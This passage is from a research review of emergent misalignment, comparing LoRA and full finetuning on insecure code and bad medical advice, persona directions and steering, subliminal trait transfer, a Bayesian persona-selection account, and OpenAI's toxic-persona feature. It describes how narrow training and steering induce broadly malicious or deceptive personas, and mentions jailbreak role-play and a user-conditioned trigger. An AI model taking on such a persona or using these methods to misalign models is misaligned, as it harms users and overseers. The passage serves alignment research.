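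They then trained one of the Qwen models on the financial advice with several learning schedules, which set how the step size η changes during a run. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly, sometimes with restarts that raise it again, and a cyclic schedule raises and lowers it repeatedly. Large steps late in a run might move the model from one low-loss region to another. Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in score. It was about 16 points out of 100 on 24 standard questions, but only 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. When they cut the larger set to 24 questions, the difference rose to 14 points. The large differences were therefore mostly noise, and no schedule gave an equally good fit with clearly less spread.

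This doesn't prove that no such solution exists. Zhang and colleagues note that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum, and runs with the same learning rate did have very similar loss curves. A schedule changes the length of the steps and affects their direction only indirectly. In the toy model of the previous section, every schedule that reaches zero loss ends at the same partly broad solution, although a perfectly narrow one fits the data just as well. The toy model would also produce more spread as the loss fell, since the general tendency and the narrow rule grow together. Neither result can show that the narrow solution is less efficient. The schedule test also covers only one model, one dataset and LoRA.

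### The same insecure code with LoRA and with full finetuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, compared rank-32 LoRA with full finetuning. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-32B for one pass over the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original emergent misalignment experiment, then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code. Their misalignment rate is a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, so it is lower than the usual rate, which excludes incoherent answers.

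The chat model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full finetuning. The base model, which has had no chat training, showed the same contrast at lower rates (1.8% and 0.06%). Compared with training on secure code, training on insecure code raised the misalignment rate by 3.3 percentage points with LoRA (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3) and by 0.2 points with full finetuning (the interval includes zero). The difference between LoRA and full finetuning held in four more training runs of each kind.

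The fully finetuned model may show little misalignment because it answers in code rather than prose. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by asking a coding version of the model to reason step by step before answering. About nine in ten answers were then prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned. When they varied the learning rate and the number of passes for full finetuning, the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers never exceeded 1.6%.

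They then trained LoRA at several ranks. To see what changed inside the model, they subtracted the average residual stream over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. This gives a persona direction, which tracks what kind of character is speaking. They also measured how finetuning had shifted the model's average activations on a fixed set of texts. The cosine between this shift and the persona direction is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

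| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full finetuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

(The LoRA rates here come from a separate series with one run per rank, which is why rank 32 has 5.1% and not 3.4%.)

These cosines are small but not negligible, since two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. Still, a cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction.

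The negative cosine seems to come from full finetuning itself and not from anything the model learned about security holes. Full finetuning on secure code also moved the model against the persona direction, by nearly as much as insecure code did. The averages over four runs were −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code. Only the positive movement under LoRA separates insecure from secure code. That result also needs some caution, because Drake and Eberstadt extracted the direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned, so some agreement is built in.

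A second direction, the line from the chat model back to the base model, helps rule out the simpler explanation that finetuning just wears away the chat model's safety training. All four finetuned chat models had moved a long way back toward the base model (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80), regardless of the training method and whether the code was secure or insecure. Three of the four showed almost no broad misalignment, so this movement cannot be enough to cause it.

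They explain the effect of rank by proposing that a low-rank update has too few independent directions to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so amplifying a malicious persona that the model already represents is an easier way to lower the loss. With more directions available, training can build the dedicated mechanism. The chat model's weights give some support to this explanation. The update from LoRA on insecure code lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times for the secure-code and full-finetuning updates.

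The results vary with model size. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. A shortage of directions is therefore not enough to produce the broad solution, and the model must also have a persona that helps with the task.

### Bad medical advice

Drake and Eberstadt call insecure code covert data because nothing in the answers signals harm, whereas bad medical advice is overt because the text recommends something harmful.

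Full finetuning did not prevent broad misalignment when the data was overt. After training on bad medical advice, 22.1% of the chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. The 7-billion-weight model reached about 24%. So full finetuning kept the effect of insecure code narrow but let the effect of bad medical advice spread widely in the same model.

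The obvious explanation is that training on more explicitly harmful answers causes broader misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers in four datasets rated for how explicitly harmful they were, then compared these ratings with misalignment after full finetuning. The last column is explained below.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm (0–100) | Misaligned answers | Size of the loss slope along the persona direction |
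|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The order of the three kinds of advice is the reverse of what that explanation predicts. Each figure is an average over the base and chat versions, with one training run per model, but the differences are large.

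They also tested whether full finetuning keeps the insecure-code lesson narrow because its weight changes are so large. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. If the broad lesson required a smaller weight change, a strong enough penalty should have pushed the model toward it. But the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, and broad misalignment stayed near zero. Misaligned answers rose from one in 800 to nine in 800 at the strongest penalty, which Drake and Eberstadt treat as noise. The penalized model apparently learned neither lesson. Each setting was run only once, and the experiment does not show whether a penalty would reduce misalignment where there was some to begin with.

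A third possibility is that full finetuning first strengthens the persona and later suppresses it. The saved checkpoints show no sign of this. After 11 steps, when most answers were still prose, 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, and no later checkpoint had more. Meanwhile, the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. The researchers also cut the finished weight update down to its strongest few directions, to check whether later changes were hiding an early movement toward the persona. The cosine was negative however many directions they kept.

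### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt combine these results into an account with two variables: the distance between the task's natural solution and the region of broad misalignment in the model's representations, and the training method's capacity, roughly how many independent directions it can change. If the task is distant and capacity is low, the existing persona is the easiest solution to learn, and misalignment spreads. With high capacity, training builds a narrow mechanism instead. If the task is close, as medical advice is supposed to be, learning it moves the model into that region whatever the method.

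They did not test LoRA on bad medical advice, where the account predicts broad misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with LoRA on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports, and misalignment often spread strongly to the other domains. This fits the prediction, though the model and data were different.

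Distance is the weak part of the account, because Drake and Eberstadt's one geometric measure barely separates medical advice from code. They rely instead on a "loss-shortcut probe", which adds a little of the persona direction to the model's activations and tests whether the loss on the training answers falls. In the chat model before finetuning, the slope of the loss on insecure code was −0.52, so a small step toward the persona lowered the loss. A random direction had a slope of about zero. After full finetuning on insecure code, the slope for the persona direction was only −0.004. By then the model had another way to produce the answers, and adding the persona direction made almost no difference to the loss.

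This is the most direct evidence that the persona can be a shortcut, but secure code had a slope of −0.37 in the same test, so about 70% of the effect appears even with harmless code. This may be because the direction came from models trained on code and also encodes something about code. The slope also describes only a very small step, and the curvature of the loss may matter for larger ones.

The last column of the table gives the size of the slope in each fully finetuned model. Ranking the four datasets by slope size gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, which would happen by chance about one time in 24. These slopes are of limited use as a warning because they come from models that have already been trained, and anyone who has such a model can ask it the eight questions instead.

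The probe did worse on the 7-billion-weight model. Its slope on insecure code was near zero, as expected, because code training doesn't misalign that model. But its slope after medical training was also tiny (0.013), even though about 24% of the model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that medical advice causes misalignment directly, without a shortcut. But they say the same of the larger model, where medical advice had the largest slope, though they warn against comparing slopes across model sizes.

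The clearest counterexample is GPT-4o, which became broadly misaligned after full finetuning on insecure code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports similar results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but these are weaker evidence because they come from OpenAI's finetuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service finetunes models, as Nief, Fu and colleagues point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5, but they cannot measure this distance. As long as the distance can be chosen for each model after seeing the results, the account can fit almost any result. In their trial with Google's Gemma-2-27B, finetuning on insecure code roughly doubled the rate of insecure code in the model's programs,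 while broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that just misses statistical significance.

### Adding and removing the persona direction

The results so far don't show whether the persona direction can cause misalignment or only accompanies it. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. In one case, they took it from a misaligned version of the base model and added it to the activations of a model trained on secure code. Of 2,000 answers, 67 were misaligned, compared with 3 when they added nothing and 1 when they added a random direction of the same length. The effect was real but small across three training runs, with an average of 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They dropped a fourth run because its source model gave only one misaligned answer,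 too few to calculate a direction from.

Removing a persona direction had a larger effect. In the model trained on bad medical advice, deleting its own persona direction from a group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, with no loss of coherence. Deleting a random direction or the direction found with insecure code had no effect. After correcting for patterns shared by all activations, the medical-advice and insecure-code directions had a cosine of only 0.27, and directions from other pairs of datasets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. The misaligned persona is therefore probably a family of partly similar characters, with different data bringing out different ones.

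Deleting the persona direction from a finished model helps, but subtracting it during training made misalignment worse in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt. They subtracted the direction from the activations throughout full finetuning of the 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase was 23 to 27 percentage points in each of three training runs, while subtracting random directions left the rate at or below its usual level.

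They attribute this to compensation. The training answers are harmful, and subtracting the persona direction makes harmful answers less likely, so the loss stays high until the weights produce more of that direction. When the subtraction ends, the weights still produce the extra amount. Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same logic in reverse, adding a persona vector during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to learn the trait.

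Two other measures reduced misalignment from training on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight model with LoRA while deleting the persona direction at every step, then tested it without the deletion. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they had deleted a random direction instead. They also tried an inoculation prompt, an instruction that requests or excuses the unwanted behavior during training and is removed for testing. Their prompt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none out of 800.

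They conclude that removing the persona direction helps with covert data and can backfire with overt data. That may be right, but the two experiments also differ in model size, training method and type of intervention. The type of intervention could matter a great deal, because a model can cancel a fixed subtraction by producing more of the direction, but this doesn't work when the direction is deleted entirely. The obvious comparison, deleting the direction during training on medical advice, is missing.

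They also ran the opposite test, steering the smaller model toward the persona while it trained on insecure code. This caused no more misalignment than steering it in a random direction. Since that model hardly becomes misaligned from insecure code under any method, the result doesn't show much about the larger one.

### Other differences between LoRA and full finetuning

LoRA and full finetuning can perform almost equally well on the training task. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full finetuning's improvement over the pretrained model. A developer who checks only the training task would have little reason to suspect that the two models might behave differently elsewhere.

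LoRA and full finetuning need very different learning rates, however. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full finetuning. Drake and Eberstadt used 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full finetuning. Their variant of LoRA multiplies its update by about 11 at rank 32, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, their LoRA models may well have been trained more lightly than their fully finetuned ones. Perhaps a model shows the broad lesson when lightly trained and the narrow one when thoroughly trained, whatever the method. Even the earliest checkpoints from full finetuning showed no broad misalignment, which is evidence against this. A LoRA run at a higher learning rate would be a better test.

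The choice of learning rate has already led to one mistaken conclusion in this area. Nief and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" that trains on the numbers picks up the trait. This is an extreme case of broad generalization, because the numbers do not mention animals. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent with full finetuning, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best learning rate for each rank, and found that the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256.

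The contrast with full finetuning was much sharper than for insecure code. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 update named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully finetuned student. Each figure comes from the learning rate that gave that method the most transfer, so a typical run may show less.

Full finetuning on 500,000 sequences also transferred the trait strongly, so LoRA isn't necessary. New examples mattered more than repetition. Higher-rank students acquired less of the trait from forty passes over 10,000 sequences than from two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues reason that a student can memorize a small dataset, but memorizing requires storing more with each new example, while a general trait that explains all the examples takes the same amount of storage however many there are. This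 is the trade-off in the compression formula of Marty and colleagues, and its surprising result was that more data from a narrow source made the broad change more likely.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained students on numbers from teachers given a trait with a steering vector. The students also showed the traits under full finetuning, but at lower rates than with rank-8 LoRA.

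A trait that spreads across topics, from numbers to animals, can still depend on a cue in the context. Nief and colleagues found that students trained under Qwen's default system prompt mostly lost their teacher's preference when that prompt was missing. With a rank-32 update, a student from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the training prompt but only 13% under an empty prompt, close to the 9% for an untrained model.

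LoRA and full finetuning also change the weights differently. A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular vectors list those directions in order of strength. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) builds on Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that LoRA adds strong new singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that are unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Full finetuning produced none. Weakening the intruder dimensions restored some of the model's original behavior, so they had caused part of the forgetting.

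Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA learns less than full finetuning and forgets less of what the model could already do. Liu and colleagues, in their optimizer experiments on GPT-2, attribute that result to testing each method at a single learning rate. With a lower rate, full finetuning also learned less and forgot less, and they could always find a fully finetuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. General claims about what LoRA does to a model are probably unreliable unless they rest on comparisons across a range of learning rates.

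### When the broad solution is the simpler one

We can use several of the simplicity measures from the previous section to test whether the broad solution is simpler, and the result depends on the measure and the case.

If "simple" means that few independent directions have to change, the claim holds for insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B and for a love of cats, where the lowest ranks gave the most spread, but it fails for insecure code on the two smaller Qwen2.5 models. It also doesn't fit the medical case well. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the weight update from full finetuning on bad medical advice to its strongest directions, then added the others back, and misalignment kept rising as they restored more. The broad solution there occupies many directions, and gradient descent found it with no limit on rank to encourage it. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that full finetuning on many sequences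 transferred the trait without producing a low-rank update.

"Simple" could instead mean a small change to the weights. Rank-256 LoRA barely transferred the trait from 10,000 sequences, but when Feng and colleagues penalized the size of the update, it transferred the trait about as well as an unpenalized rank-8 update. For a preference about animals, the broad change seems to be the smaller one. Drake and Eberstadt's penalty had no comparable effect for insecure code. One possible reason is that a stronger love of cats slightly improves the model's predictions on every number sequence, while malice does little to help it predict which security flaw to write.

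These weight penalties also had the opposite effect to the KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used to keep misalignment narrow. A weight penalty only limits the size of the weight change, so it favors whichever solution needs the smallest change. A penalty on the model's outputs can directly keep its answers on other topics from changing, if training applies the penalty to those topics.

A third test of whether the broad lesson is simpler is whether the model learns it first. In the full finetuning run on insecure code, the narrow skill appeared within the first 11 steps, but the broad persona never appeared, even briefly. This is evidence against the broad lesson being simpler in this sense.

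Feng and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the trait also matters, because a very low rank may be too restrictive to represent a complex trait. In a small test with networks that classify handwritten digits, transfer was strongest at ranks 8 to 64 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. A favorite animal is a very simple trait, so the strong effect at rank 1 may not hold for a detailed character or a value.

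## Training data as evidence about a character

Training on insecure code can bring out a malicious character in a model. One explanation is that the answers in the dataset make some authors more plausible than others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of chat assistants, though they do not claim it as original.

Their account begins with pretraining. To continue a story, a forum argument or a politician's speech, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. Pretraining therefore teaches it many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. A chat is like a script with lines for a user and "the Assistant", and the model predicts the Assistant's lines. On this view, later training mostly changes what sort of character the model takes the Assistant to be. Marks and colleagues compare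 the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

One way to predict the effect of a training example is to ask what sort of character would respond to the request that way. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character. For example, someone who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than to be a competent, honest assistant. Malicious people also give bad advice about medicine and money.

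On this account, a model should also learn about the Assistant from statements that describe its behavior, without seeing examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although none of the training text showed Pangolin doing so.

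### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this inference. Let P(c) be the probability that the Assistant is character c, and let P(y | x, c) be the probability that c gives answer y to request x. After one training example, the new probability of c is proportional to P(c) · P(y | x, c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant is competent and honest with probability 98%, careless with probability 1.9% and malicious with probability 0.1%. When asked for ordinary code, the competent character leaves an undisclosed security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 60%. If the user instead asks for vulnerable code to teach a security class, the competent and malicious characters both supply it 90% of the time, and the careless one manages it 60% of the time.

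| Training examples seen | Competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 insecure answer, no purpose stated | 60.9% | 35.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 insecure answers, no purpose stated | Nearly 0 | 37.3% | 62.7% |
| 10 insecure answers, no purpose stated | Nearly 0 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 10 insecure answers, teaching purpose stated | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Carelessness explains a single bad answer much better than malice does. Malice becomes the better explanation as the examples accumulate, because a careless programmer would often get the code right by luck, and every answer in this dataset is bad. When the request states a teaching purpose, a competent programmer and a malicious one are equally likely to give the same answer, so the answer is no evidence of malice.

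The example leaves out an odder character, who plants security holes in code but is decent in everything else. Suppose this character starts out a thousand times less likely than the malicious one but plants a hole 99% of the time. It becomes more likely than the malicious one after 14 examples, and the original dataset has 6,000. So Bayes' rule predicts broad misalignment only if the malicious character fits the data about as well as the odd one, or if the model has no ready representation of someone so odd.

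Finetuning also differs from Bayes' rule in that the order of the evidence affects the result. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. The misalignment rate fell to zero after only 120 examples. If every example counted equally, 120 secure examples could hardly outweigh 6,000 insecure ones.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that finetuning is simply conditioning, in the sense of probability theory, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They note, for example, that small models finetuned on hard chess puzzles seem to gain a skill they didn't have before. Their main argument needs only the weaker claim that gradient descent tends to adapt an existing character rather than build new behavior from nothing. They expect this because chat training consists almost entirely of dialogues whose target answers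 a human-like character could plausibly give, so adapting an existing character is a simple way to fit them. This is the same reasoning as in Anguita and colleagues' account, where finetuning more easily changes features that pretraining used, but nobody has measured how easily it changes characters in a language model.

### Archaic bird names

Betley and colleagues tested the idea on harmless data by finetuning GPT-4.1 to answer requests to name a bird with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a broad 19th-century persona. Marks and colleagues mention that a model trained this way gave the number of US states as 38. The country had 26 states in 1838 and 38 only between 1876 and 1889, so the model seems to have learned the rough period rather than the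 book's date.

The answer makes sense if the model represents the speaker as someone from the 19th century. A rule about birds would not change the number of states the model gives, and damage to its safety training can't easily explain the answer, since nothing about it is unsafe.

The result depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in one open model and no significant effect in another, Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues reran the experiment on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b with 600 examples in which a user called Michael received archaic bird names. They asked the finetuned models ten general questions about subjects such as diseases, money and new inventions. At most 10% of the answers to Michael showed the persona. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for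 Gemma, while the rate for other names stayed low.

These rates are probably too high, because the judge was lenient. In a related set of runs, a human rater reviewed 220 answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments but no consistent speaker.

### OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature

If finetuning changes the Assistant's character, the change should be visible in the model's activations. OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each active on few inputs. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, and it produced 2.1 million features. They used pretraining text because they expected the features that matter for generalization to form during pretraining.

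*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how researchers narrowed these features down to ten. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after finetuning it on wrong answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. This kind of before-and-after comparison is called model diffing. They took 1,000 of the features that had risen and added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

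The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples include a Second World War German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowd in a market square, and a man selling a surefire system for seducing women. In chat data, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. OpenAI's researchers call it the "toxic persona" or "misaligned persona" feature.

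Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers. Steering the finetuned models away from it reduced misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice. The rise in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

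The researchers chose these ten features because they cause misalignment, so it isn't surprising that steering with them has that effect. The features' link to villains in ordinary text is better evidence for the persona account, because the researchers didn't use that link to choose them.

Several of the other features concern sarcasm, which makes sense because joking characters, like villains, give bad advice. Some training answers were obviously wrong, such as advice never to see a doctor, and others were subtly wrong. Models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on the subtle ones, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a different sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Different data therefore seem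 to bring out different mixtures of characters, although the comparison of sarcasm features used only one training run per dataset.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader gave high scores to those with wrong advice or vulnerable code. This also caused broad misalignment in many domains, and more of it in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training.

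The result matters because a score carries far less information than a written answer. A model finetuned on thousands of written answers might copy a malicious character from them in detail, but a series of scores can't describe one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* concludes that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models rewarded for wrong answers named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", and models rewarded for correct answers mentioned such characters less often.

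### Finding the persona before finetuning

OpenAI identified its feature using models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further finetuning, to compare two explanations of why training on a narrow task changes behavior on other topics. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about their author, and training revises a representation of the author that the model uses on every topic. On the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behavior.

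To extract the persona, Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt and then read that answer twice, once after a description of the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once after a description of a carefully cautious writer. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. He averaged this difference over the answer and repeated the procedure for twelve questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code). For each field, he kept the four directions that best captured the differences.

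The directions from different fields had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones would score 0.0008. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across fields (0.801), but only about 18% of the shared persona directions lay within those style directions, so a reckless tone of voice explains at most a small part of the shared persona directions.

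#### The first training step

The inference account predicts that insecure code should push a model toward misalignment more strongly than the same code written for a class. Nadaf tested this on the very first training step. For a question unrelated to the training data, let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The first step of the Adam optimizer moves every weight by nearly the same amount, in the direction

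u = −sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the slope of the training loss. The effect of a small step in this direction on M is proportional to the inner product ⟨∇M, u⟩, where ∇M is the slope of M with respect to the weights. A positive value means that the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

The value was higher for insecure code than for the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of questions. This can't be just because the insecure answers were more surprising to the model and so produced larger slopes, since u keeps only the sign of each slope. But the difference was small, about 7% of the level the two datasets shared.

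That shared level doesn't measure malice, because a first step on harmless chat pushed the model toward the misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. Insecure code with its answers shuffled among the requests pushed it further still. Nadaf has no explanation for this. Only the comparison between two framings of the same code is evidence about intent. The first step also predicted how M would change over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because some questions were easier to move than others under either dataset.

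#### Deleting and adding the persona

Nadaf next finetuned the model on harmful advice while deleting the persona directions from three of its layers. If h is the residual stream and the columns of Q are the persona directions, the deletion replaces h with

h − QQᵀh

at every token throughout training. He turned it off before testing. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% across 2,100 answers, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

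Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt did the same kind of deletion on models of two other sizes, with a different finetuning method, and that broad misalignment fell in both. But misalignment rose when they subtracted a fixed amount of a persona direction during training on bad medical advice. This fits their idea that a model can compensate for a subtraction, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

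The deletion also removed the behavior the training was meant to teach. The share of harmful answers within the training domain fell from 90.2% to zero, and a model can't generalize a narrow behavior it never learned. Nadaf cautions that this measure uses the same alignment scores as the broad one, so the two results aren't independent. He can't tell whether the deletion removed misalignment in particular or the ability to portray any bad character. The random control is also weak, because four random directions out of 5,120 carry almost none of the model's activity. He did not run a control that removed as much activity as deleting the persona directions did.

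The timing of the intervention also mattered. Deleting the directions from an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment, and blocking weight updates along the same directions during training had no effect.

Adding the persona to the original model involves no training, so it avoids the problem of the lost lesson. As Nadaf increased the strength of the leading persona direction, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. A description of a reckless writer was therefore enough to find a direction that makes this model broadly misaligned.

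#### No flat direction

A strong form of the inference account predicts that the persona directions are flat, meaning that the model can move along them with hardly any increase in loss. This would explain why a persona shifts so easily. Nadaf measured how the loss rises with distance t from the starting point. At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises in proportion to t², while along a flat direction the exponent would be above 2. The exponent was 2.00 for both the persona directions and random ones. The method correctly gave 4.00 for an artificially flat direction.

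He also examined the weight changes of three misaligned models and found the directions they shared. The loss was about seven times as curved along these directions as along random ones, so changing the persona does not seem to involve moving in an unusually flat direction. This is another reason to doubt that flatness predicts what a finetuned model learns. However, these directions are in the weights, and nobody has measured how they relate to the persona directions in the activations.

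#### Inference or accumulation

Nadaf concludes that the results favor the inference account, but the two accounts seem harder to separate than that. Suppose a direction that represents reckless writers makes harmful text more likely on every topic. Gradient descent would strengthen it simply because doing so lowers the loss, as it strengthens the general tendency in the toy model from the second section. The direction would exist before training, and adding or deleting it would have the effects that Nadaf found. An inference about the author and a side effect of optimization may therefore be two descriptions of the same process.

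The accounts do differ on the effect of spreading bad data across fields. If bad answers are evidence about the author, the same number of them should be more persuasive when they come from several fields. Training on four fields together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than adding up four separately trained updates did. The result reversed when Nadaf used the full difference M, which also counts the aligned answers. The rates of misaligned answers didn't settle the question either.

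The best evidence that models infer a character from training data is therefore the effect of intent, where the answers stay the same and only the request changes. Results from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are weak evidence about this effect. After training, a judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs, the opposite of the expected order. The gap between the two datasets appears in the first training step but not in the model's later answers. Betley and colleagues first reported the gap in GPT-4o, which remains the stronger case. Nadaf's results also come from a single chat-trained model finetuned with LoRA, so they don't show whether pretraining or chat training created the persona.

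### Answers the model knows to be false

If training answers are evidence about a character, their effect should depend on what the model already knows. A wrong sum suggests a mistake if the speaker believes it, but a liar or a joker if the speaker knows better. Marks and colleagues similarly predict that a model trained to claim it doesn't know its system prompt will become more willing to lie than one trained to say it can't reveal the prompt.

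Villegas-Suarez and colleagues finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In examples generated with a smaller model, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The training answers contained no harmful advice, but as the math answers became more wrong, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones.

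After finetuning, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still preferred the correct ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment. Their first experiment can't establish this, because very wrong answers are also more absurd. Absurd answers could suggest a character who doesn't take the user seriously, whether or not the model still prefers the correct ones.

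A second experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts from current events, it compared two sets of training answers that asserted the same false outcome. For one set, the model was simply instructed to assert the falsehood. For the other, it was given a description of a coherent world in which the claim was true. These prompts were removed before finetuning. Training on the answers written with the world description produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

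They also measured how strongly each finetuned model still represented the true fact, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Among models trained to assert the falsehood without a story, the strength of this representation correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. This fits the persona account well, since a character who believes the falsehood is not lying when it asserts it. The result is still a correlation across 12 facts, and the two kinds of training answers also differed in wording.

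Persona vectors gave mixed results. Finetuning on wrong answers moved the models toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). But when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues examined the single-fact datasets with eight persona vectors before training, the two false versions looked much the same. If the story changes what the answers imply about the speaker, these vectors don't detect it. Screening for harmful content would not have helped either, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

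### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

Someone who learns that a character is malicious can usually predict how that character would describe itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) compared the behavior and self-descriptions of Qwen2.5-32B models trained on six harmful datasets. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

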